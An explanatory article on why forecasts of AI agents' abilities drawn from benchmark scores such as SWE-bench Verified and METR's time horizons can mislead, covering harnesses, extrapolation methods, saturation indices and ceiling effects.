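# Why forecasts of AI agents' abilities from recent papers can mislead

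## How a published score becomes a forecast

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or files. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text and code. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually a single percentage. To forecast what agents will be able to do in the next year or two, people commonly extrapolate from the percentages in recent papers.

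Companies use benchmark scores to decide which programming tools to buy, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). OpenAI uses benchmarks to forecast how far its models will be able to act without supervision. But getting from a percentage on a test to a prediction about, say, the work of programmers in two years' time takes several steps of inference, each of which can fail on its own. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a convenient example because AI companies long treated it as their standard measure of progress in programming.

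### What the agent gets, and what counts as a pass

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, most of them real bug fixes, from twelve projects written in the programming language Python. The tasks come from a larger benchmark, *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept a pull request only if the project's maintainers had accepted it, it resolved a reported problem, and it came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. For the Verified version, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of these tasks, with three developers reviewing each one (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI removed any task in which at least one of the three found a serious flaw, and picked the 500 from the rest.

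One of the 500 tasks comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that kernS, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The agent gets this report and all of sympy's code from before the maintainers fixed the bug, but not their fix or the tests. It has to find the fault and submit a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. In the parent benchmark, the average report is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code. The maintainers' fix changed about 33 lines on average, so a good part of the work is finding the right place to make the change.

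Next, a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. A grader can be a program, a model or a person, and here it is a program that runs two sets of tests. The tests in the first set failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the sympy task, they include a check that kernS now turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the correct expression. The tests in the second set passed on the old code and must still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. An attempt gets no credit if any test in either set fails. The score is the percentage of tasks that the agent resolves.

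The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are mostly small. The developers who screened them estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than fifteen minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. Brand and Denain (*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025) report that nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that 87% are bug fixes rather than new features or reorganisations of existing code.

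A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness to turn that text into actions. The harness (also called a scaffold) is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and retries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a deliberately simple harness, which its *SWE-bench Verified* describes in detail. In each turn, the model runs a command or edits a file, sees the output, and is reminded how much of its text budget remains. The model has no network connection, and Epoch AI deletes each project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human-written fix. Epoch AI's scores cover only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines.

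Other teams build far more elaborate harnesses, such as ones that write several patches and then choose among them. The SWE-bench website therefore has both a full leaderboard, which mixes systems of every design, and a separate one for models all run in the same minimal harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness can make a large difference. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller version of SWE-bench in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one. The effort that goes into the harness, prompts and computing to get the best performance out of a model is called elicitation.

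A score also depends on how many attempts the agent gets and how many of them must succeed. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of success each time it tries a task. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is above 98%. A score such as "70% on SWE-bench Verified" is therefore incomplete without the model, the harness, the tasks that actually ran and the number of tries.

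### Four things a forecast can be about

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads that figure, 70% on SWE-bench Verified, in a vendor's slides, concludes that the model can sort and fix incoming bugs, and reorganises a team around it. The director goes straight from a test result to a staffing decision. Public forecasts often blur the same distinction between test performance and practical use. Brand and Denain mention a prediction by Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, that coding would be largely automated within the year. "Largely automated" could refer to what the best models can do, what the tools on sale do for their buyers, or what programmers no longer do themselves. Each meaning would need different evidence.

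It helps to write the possibilities out. Imagine a forecaster in August 2024, when OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified and its model GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks in the best harness that OpenAI tried. A short-range forecast looks up to about two years ahead, so the forecaster writes four sentences about August 2026:

1. The best agent will score above 80% on SWE-bench Verified.
2. The best agents will be able to fix four out of five small, clearly described bugs in any Python project, including private ones.
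3. A company that buys a coding agent will find that its engineers can accept four out of five of the agent's bug fixes without reworking them.
4. Most software companies will leave routine bugs to agents and will have reorganised their teams to match.

The first sentence is about a future benchmark score, which anyone can check against a leaderboard. It came true early, as the top score was 80.9% by February 2026. There is no leaderboard for the other three. The second is about an ability, the third about what a product does for its users, and the fourth about how much people use the product and what changes as a result.

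A forecaster could be right about the score and wrong about the ability. The twelve projects are public and famous, and a model may do better on them than on code it has never processed. An agent may also have an ability that the test does not reveal. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful manifestation. A benchmark records performance under one set of conditions. Even where performance is a good guide to competence, that competence may cover only a narrow range of tasks. Brand and Denain think a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. They do not think it would settle much about software engineering as a whole, since the test leaves out system design and most work on new features.

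A published benchmark score could be accurate while a forecast based on it is wrong. The bug reports in a company's queue may be less clear than the benchmark's, and an engineer may reject a working patch because it is hard to read or solves the problem in the wrong place. The product on sale may also use a cheaper model than the one in the paper, or stop sooner to save money.

A good product can go unused because of its price, a company's security rules or habit, and a mediocre one can spread quickly because competitors have it. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four successive stages: methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and adaptation, when people and organisations change how they work. In its programming example, the language model belongs to the first stage, the AI code editor to the second, and individuals who make simple apps with it to the third. A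 benchmark score measures the first stage, while an engineering director's plan to use agents depends on the last.

### The argument in six premises

Few forecasters write out their whole argument, which usually begins by extending a line through past scores. For example, one model in a freely available harness scored 33.2% in August 2024, and the best result from anyone in February 2026 was 80.9%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but forecasters often connect such points. A straight line through them rises about 2.65 points a month and reaches 100% roughly seven months after February 2026. A line through only the last six months of that period, when the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, rises one point a month and reaches 100% about nineteen months after February 2026. The forecaster picks a line, reads off a date, and predicts what agents will be doing for people by then. That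 prediction depends on six premises.

1. **The trend continues.** Whatever pushed scores up (larger models, better training, better harnesses) goes on pushing at about the same rate, or at a rate that the forecaster can predict.
2. **The benchmark can still register progress.** A straight line runs on past 100%, but a score cannot. Every benchmark has a ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice, and faulty tasks can hold that ceiling well below 100%. The benchmark also has to stay in use for as long as the forecast runs. OpenAI dropped this one after eighteen months because of faulty tests and leaked answers, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.
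3. **The score reflects the ability.** Agents pass because they can do this kind of task, and fail because they cannot.
4. **Published scores are a fair sample.** The results that reach print resemble the results that one would see if every team published every run, on every benchmark it had tried, without delay.
5. **Passing the test means acceptable work.** A patch that satisfies the hidden tests is one that the person who needed it would take.
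6. **A research system soon reaches users in the same form.** The model, harness and computing budget behind the published score turn up, within the period of the forecast, in something that people outside the laboratory can use and afford.

Not every forecast needs all six. Predicting the top of the leaderboard requires only the first two and the fourth. A claim about ability also requires the third, and a claim about what a product does for its buyers requires all six. A claim about use and its effects requires more than these six, because people may not have changed how they work even when a good product is available. The later a forecast's target comes in the list of four, the less of its support can come from benchmark papers.

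Suppose a forecaster gives each of the six premises a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real premises are seldom independent and rarely just true or false. But it shows that an argument can be convincing at each step even when the chance that every step holds is only slightly better than even.

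There is a further difficulty that the multiplication misses. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that good evidence for each step does not add up to good evidence for the whole unless the steps actually meet. He writes this as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, "Warr" means that an inference has enough support for the purpose at hand, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference that runs from the start of the first to the end of the second. For the steps to meet, the system, the range of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period at the end of the first must match those at the start of the second, or else someone has to supply separate evidence that bridges the gap.

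One study might find that agents with high scores on SWE-bench Verified also fix bugs in unfamiliar projects, and another that programmers at a bank save time with a coding assistant. If the assistant runs on a different model, and the bank's programmers check everything it writes, the two studies together do not show that a higher benchmark score will save the bank more time, even if both are sound. The bank could rely on its own study and ignore the benchmark, which may well be wiser, but then its forecast would not use the published scores.

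### Bias and spread

A failed premise does not by itself make a forecast too optimistic. Forecasts can be unreliable because of bias, where the errors run in one direction, or spread, where they run in both, and the two problems have different remedies.

Say that a forecaster predicts the scores on ten benchmarks a year ahead, and that every prediction turns out ten points too high. That is pure bias. The average error is ten points, and once the forecaster has noticed it, subtracting ten from the next prediction should repair most of the damage. Now say that five of the predictions are ten points too high and five are ten points too low. The average error is zero, so there is nothing to subtract, and yet each single prediction is as far off as before. Statisticians combine the two in one formula:

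mean squared error = bias² + variance

This comes to 100 + 0 in the first case and 0 + 100 in the second. The remedy for the second is to give each prediction a wider range.

The direction of some errors is predictable. Answers that leaked into a model's training data should raise its score above its ability, and tests that reject correct patches should lower its score. Publishing only good results would make agents look better than they are, while a long delay before publication would make them look worse because readers see results from older systems. A change in the trend could make a forecast too high or too low. Several of these errors can affect the same number and may partly cancel, so a forecast can be right even though two of its premises were wrong. Someone who knows only that benchmark scores are "inflated" and lowers every forecast is correcting for errors in one direction. If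 the errors ran in both directions, the lowered forecasts will be too low on average, and their range will still be too narrow.

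## Extending a trend in scores

A forecast from published scores assumes that progress will continue at a predictable rate. Straight lines through the scores on SWE-bench Verified gave two dates a year apart, but researchers have two more careful methods. One predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then uses that rating to predict a benchmark score that cannot exceed 100%. The other tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete instead of percentage scores, because length has no upper limit.

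### From release date to rating to score

Early in 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how well agents would do in January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) and RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, on which a score of 1 matches human experts).

The method starts with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The site converts these choices into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. Pimpale and colleagues took the models that no earlier model had outscored, which they call frontier models, and fitted a straight line from release date to rating:

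rating = a × (release date) + b

They then fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score, this time using every model for which they had both numbers:

score = σ(c × rating + d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The letters a, b, c and d stand for the values that fit the past data best. The output of σ is always between 0 and 1. The score climbs slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near the top. A rating increase that adds four points to a score of 50% adds fewer than two points to a score of 87%.

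Forecasting through a rating provides more data for the straight line, because nearly every leading model has a Chatbot Arena rating, while only some have a score on any particular agent benchmark. But a rating only measures a model relative to the other models on the site at the time. The straight line also relies on an assumption, because a later release date doesn't by itself make a model better. Pimpale and colleagues treat the date as a stand-in for better algorithms and more computing power in training, both of which had been growing steadily.

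To see how well the method worked, they ran a backtest, which hides later data, makes the forecast and compares it with what happened. They used 38 models that had scores on six benchmarks, and sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted the curves to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the next one, then fitted them to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and finally used three groups to predict the fourth. They did the same for five other methods. These either left out the middle step, or replaced the rating with a principal component (a single number that captures what a model's scores on different benchmarks have in common), or started from the amount of computing used in training instead of the release date. These were the errors on frontier models:

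| Middle step | Starting from training computing | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Each number is the square root of the mean squared error, so it reflects both bias and spread. An error of 0.095 means a typical prediction missed by about nine and a half percentage points. The principal component did slightly better, at 0.082, but it requires scores on a whole set of benchmarks, which many leading models lack. Pimpale and colleagues therefore chose the rating. They note that there were few frontier models to test on, so the difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could be noise.

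The backtest's error of 0.095 probably understates the error in the agent forecasts. Some of the backtest periods were only two months long, whereas the agent forecasts looked most of a year ahead. The six benchmarks in the backtest also consisted of questions and self-contained problems rather than agent tasks, so the harness hardly affected the scores. Agents' scores depend heavily on the harness. In a simple harness with two command lines and a file editor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public harness built on the same model resolved 62.2%.

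### The January 2026 forecasts

Because of that gap, Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for the simple harness and for the best one anybody would have by January 2026. They forecast 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% for Cybench. They made only one forecast for RE-Bench, a score of 0.73, because they had no results from a heavily optimised harness.

The 87% forecast is the easiest to check. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was 80.9%, so the forecast was about six points too high, and the extra month can only have narrowed the gap. That is within the backtest error of nine and a half points. The researchers had instead warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them mostly to models from before the "reasoning" models, which spend extra computing on each answer. One possible explanation is that the S-curve's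 upper limit was too high. It was set at 100%, but OpenAI later found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct patches.

The 54% is harder to judge. A fair check would require running a model from January 2026 in the same simple harness, with the same limits of 50 messages and two million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). A company's headline score comes from a different harness, so even a very high score would not prove that 54% was too low.

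METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published later results on the RE-Bench tasks, but it counted each attempt as a pass or a fail, so its pass rates cannot be compared directly with a score of 0.73. The results do show that progress can come in jumps. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) passed between 0% and 50% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) passed between 86% and 100% of the time. The forecast's target date fell between the two releases. A smooth curve has no such jumps, so a forecast for a particular month may be far off even when the curve is right about the year.

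One close result out of five is weak support for the method, and it can't be used to judge the Cybench forecasts. The intervals that Pimpale and colleagues published better show how confident they were. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

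### Measuring tasks in human hours

The second method uses a model's time horizon, which isn't capped at 100% as a percentage score is. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to measure it.

First, people do the tasks, which are mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose solutions a program can check. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so one very slow person affects it less than they would an ordinary average. If nobody has a usable time for a task, an expert estimates one. The people doing the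 tasks know as little about the project as a new hire would, so they probably take longer than somebody who works on it every day.

Next, the model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as before, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If h is 320 minutes and β is 0.6, the model would succeed about 78% of the time on a 40-minute task, which is one eighth of h, and about 22% of the time on a task of nearly 43 hours, which is eight times h.

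Many readers misunderstand the term "time horizon". A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the figure does not show that the model can work alone for five hours. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes, its measured horizon at the time. The model always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

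The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date. An exponential curve, on which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and better than a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date.

### Three forecasts from one table

In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the table that METR (2026) published with an enlarged set of tasks, at 320 minutes. The model had come out in November 2025. To forecast the best horizon n days later, a forecaster needs only a doubling time D:

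horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(n/D)

The same table yields three values of D, depending on how far back the fit goes.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 92 hours |

The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest, although all three start from the same model and use the same measurements. The arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one over the others. The longest series has the most data but includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which companies built very differently from today's agents. The shortest series reflects current methods but covers only two years, so its growth rate may be temporary.

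The disagreement grows with the length of the forecast. Three months ahead, the fastest line is about 1.5 times as high as the slowest, and two years ahead it is about 22 times as high. The choice of period therefore matters little when predicting the next release but a lot when predicting 2028.

The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The forecast for November 2026 ranges from about ten hours, using the longest doubling time and the low end of the interval, to over 200 hours, using the shortest doubling time and the high end.

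Changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

### How a correction moved recent values

In March 2026, METR found a mistake in the way it had been fitting the curves. METR explains that the fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only among the very longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore made the horizons of strong models look longer than they were.

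Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours, the first published figure according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, to 11 hours and 59 minutes.

The three doubling times come from the January table, before this correction. If the correction lowered the 320 minutes by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the fastest forecast for November 2026 would fall from 92 hours to 73. The doubling time would probably also lengthen a little, because the correction lowered the recent end of the trend more than the early end. But at a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction means the trend would reach any given level only about a month later.

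Other choices can change the estimated horizon more than the mistake did. When METR fitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as though the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. The better record shortened the horizon because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Using only METR's private tasks gave seven hours and 11 minutes. Most of these alternative estimates fall within the published interval, but that interval is very wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives it as 5 to 66 hours and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The set had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model to fail.

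### What METR found in November 2026

All three forecasts for November 2026 were above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its January set of tasks unreliable, so checking the forecasts required a new set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

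*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR plots models by release date, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. For that date, the three doubling times give forecasts of about 15, 24 and 48 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the result falls between the middle and fast forecasts, nearer the fast one. It is closer still to the middle forecast of 37 hours, but that forecast is for a later date. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, also falls between the middle and fast doubling times.

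This comparison is rough because "about a work week" is a round figure reported at second hand, and the new tasks could have shifted the scale, as the previous change of tasks did. It is still evidence against the oldest and slowest trend line. Extending the full series since 2019 would have given well under half of what METR reportedly measured.

The trend also applies only to coding and similar tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this work, which improved on "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but two verbal grades are not enough to establish a trend. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check. Forecasts about such work have to use the rate of progress on coding and similar tasks,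 and there is little evidence that the rate is the same.

### What a fitted curve leaves out

A curve fitted to past scores reflects the effects of past changes but not their causes. If the causes change, the forecaster has to notice and adjust the curve.

New training methods are one example. Until late 2024, most improvement came from training larger models on more text. OpenAI then introduced models that reason at length before they answer, starting with o1, and developers could get better results by using more computing for each answer as well as for training. Pimpale and colleagues gave this as one reason their forecasts might be too low. It could also partly explain why METR's doubling time since 2024 is less than half the one since 2019, although the curve alone is not enough to establish that.

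The use of AI in AI research may be another change of this kind. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. It found that the company's own index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. A trend fitted before October 2025 would have missed the acceleration.

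Forecasters have good reasons to be careful with this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had considered most informative. METR also acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the speed-up in the public record was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR, by contrast, was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. The cause matters to forecasters because a company that is catching up will slow down when it reaches the front, whereas research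 that AI speeds up could go on accelerating.

Companies can also cancel a release or pause training. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. A cancelled release may leave a gap in the public record even though the company has the model, while a pause in training would delay the ability itself. A forecaster could have estimated the probability of either event, but not from a chart of earlier scores.

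A good exponential fit does not rule out a slowdown. Growth that will eventually level off follows an S-curve, and the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. METR does not fit S-curves to its time horizons because tiny differences in the early data lead to very different final levels. The past measurements are compatible with a plateau at either 50 or 5,000 hours.

### The case for extrapolating anyway

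Still, people who ignored the trend have often done worse than those who extended it. When METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, it estimated that they had been doubling about every seven months. Over the next nine months, horizons grew roughly sixfold, according to METR (2026). Extending the seven-month trend would have predicted growth of about 2.4 times, which is far too low, but a forecaster who expected progress to stall would have been further off.

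A METR researcher describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, the researcher's forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had arrived with a horizon of about twelve hours, which the older trend would not have reached until July. The researcher had relied too much on the slower trend, and the steeper one through recent models would have corrected the mistake.

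Experts who know far more than a chart shows have also forecast too low. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR's central estimate of the factor for Anthropic was close to 2. Greenblatt's forecast was wrong, but it was still closer than extending the old rate unchanged, which amounts to predicting a factor of 1.

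Forecasting through an intermediate measure has had some success with time horizons too. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's November update, which came after Todd's estimate, reportedly put the figure at about a work week. Naam objects that models reliably complete only much shorter tasks in the real work of AI companies. This objection is about what the horizon measures, and a trend can continue smoothly even in a quantity that matters less than people think.

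Trends in scores plausibly hold up because many separate improvements raise scores, including larger computing budgets and better training data and harnesses, and when one stalls the others can make up for it. Infobae reports that METR found no evidence at Anthropic of any major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would halt progress over the following twelve months, although METR had little confidence in that conclusion. Someone who predicts a halt should be able to name the obstacle and say roughly when it will take effect.

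Extrapolation's track record may still look better than it should. METR's chart became famous partly because its trend continued, and fewer people remember the charts whose trends broke. A forecaster can guard against this by fitting the trend over several different periods, as in the example of 19, 37 and 92 hours, and treating the spread of the results as the minimum uncertainty. New methods, cancelled releases and faster research add further uncertainty.

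## Benchmark saturation

METR had to build a new set of tasks in 2026 because the leading models could complete almost everything in the old one. Most benchmarks reach that point sooner, but a forecast depends on the benchmark still being able to measure progress. When scores are near the maximum, a large improvement in a model may add only a point or two. Researchers then switch to a harder benchmark, where scores start low again.

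### Saturation, stagnation and human-level scores

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are so close that the differences could be due to chance, and are also near the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are that close but not near the maximum, the benchmark is stagnated. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is saturated because its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to keep them out of training data, looks more like stagnation because its top five models were within 1.1 points of each other, but at about 79%.

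Scores on a stagnated benchmark can start rising again. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle requires the solver to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Scores stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In 2024 a contest entry reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle during the test, and OpenAI's first reasoning models also did well. A forecaster who extended the flat trend in 2023 would have greatly underestimated these results.

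Neither term means that models have reached human level. If skilled people average 80% on a large test, models that score 84% and 95% are both above human level, but the second is clearly better. Human baselines are often missing or measured inconsistently, which is one reason Akhtar and colleagues left them out of the definition.

### An index of saturation

To compare many benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues calculated an index from the score of the best model (s₁), the score of the fifth-best (s₅) and the number of tasks (n):

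SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce between two equally good models. R is the actual gap divided by SE. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. The exponent α controls how much the number of tasks affects the index, and Akhtar and colleagues set it to 0.5.

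They applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, many of which they found in AI companies' reports. The index was 0.7 or above for 29 of the 60, and 0.9 or above for 14 of those 29.

Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated. The share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, in a regression that included other properties, age and number of tasks had the most consistent association with saturation. A forecaster gains only a little by choosing a recent benchmark, since about two in five were already saturated.

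Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to rule out a large benefit. If privacy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the sample would show no benefit.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One of their examples is ARC-AGI, although its makers have since concluded that leading models probably trained on large numbers of similar puzzles.

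### How much the index depends on its settings

Suppose the best model scores 81% on a benchmark with 500 tasks and the fifth-best scores 78%. With α at 0.5, the formula uses the square root of 500, or about 22, as the number of tasks. The standard error is then 12 points and the index is 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. With α at 1, the formula uses all 500 tasks, so the standard error falls to 2.6 points and the index to 0.25, which counts as low.

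Akhtar and colleagues chose the lower setting because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and at full size the largest would nearly always look unsaturated. They also tested other settings, and found that using the full number of tasks barely changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same one of the five categories. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

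The index also depends, by definition, on the number of tasks. With the same scores of 81% and 78%, the index is 0.94 for 500 tasks, 0.82 for 5,000 and 0.54 for 50,000. This accounts for at least part of the finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated. The finding is therefore not independent evidence that large benchmarks stay useful for longer, although more tasks do let researchers detect smaller differences between models.

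The index also measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, not how close they are to the ceiling. A benchmark where the top five models score from 19% to 22% would get the same 0.94 as one where they score from 78% to 81%. The index can be high even for a benchmark that models have barely begun to solve. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on its 55 semi-private environments. The index for those scores is 0.98, using the fourth-best model in place of the fifth. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness.

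Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated rather than saturated. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart, because few benchmarks come with a reliable estimate of the highest achievable score.

### What a score near the ceiling hides

The S-shaped curves that Pimpale and colleagues fitted turn a model's ability into a score. Running such a curve backwards turns a score p into an estimate of ability, measured in log-odds:

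log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

If ability is measured as the log-odds of success, a score of 50% corresponds to 0 and a score of 95% to about 2.9. The sampling error of this estimate is about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of tasks and p is the score. On 500 tasks, the error is 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.21 at 95%. If ability rises by one unit a year, that is equivalent to about one month of progress at 50% and two and a half months at 95%.

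Later results contain less information about ability, but they look more precise on a chart of percentages because the error in the score shrinks from 2.2 points at 50% to 1.0 point at 95%.

Faulty tasks can cause a much larger error. If 5% of the tasks are impossible to pass, the highest possible score is 95%. A model that scores 93% has failed only 2 of the 95 points' worth of sound tasks, so its log-odds on those tasks are ln(93/2), or 3.8. A forecaster who assumes that the ceiling is 100% would calculate ln(93/7), or 2.6. If log-odds rise by one unit a year, the forecaster underestimates the model by about fifteen months of progress.

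| Share of impossible tasks | Ability implied by a score of 50% | Ability implied by a score of 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 6% | 0.1 | 4.5 |

Faulty tasks hardly affect the estimate of a model's ability when scores are around 50%. At 93%, however, the estimate depends heavily on whether 3% or 6% of the tasks are faulty, and usually nobody knows. A model that scores 93% on a benchmark of 500 tasks fails 35 of them. If 25 of those are impossible, later models can improve on only ten.

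An unnoticed ceiling on benchmark scores can also look like a slowdown in ability. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Measured in log-odds with a ceiling of 100%, the monthly rate of improvement in that period was about half the average since August 2024, when GPT-4o scored 33.2%. With a ceiling of 85%, it was about 86% of the average. The 85% ceiling is only an illustration, and the earliest score came from a less elaborate search for the best harness than the later ones. Still, the same scores are compatible with either a marked slowdown in ability or almost none.

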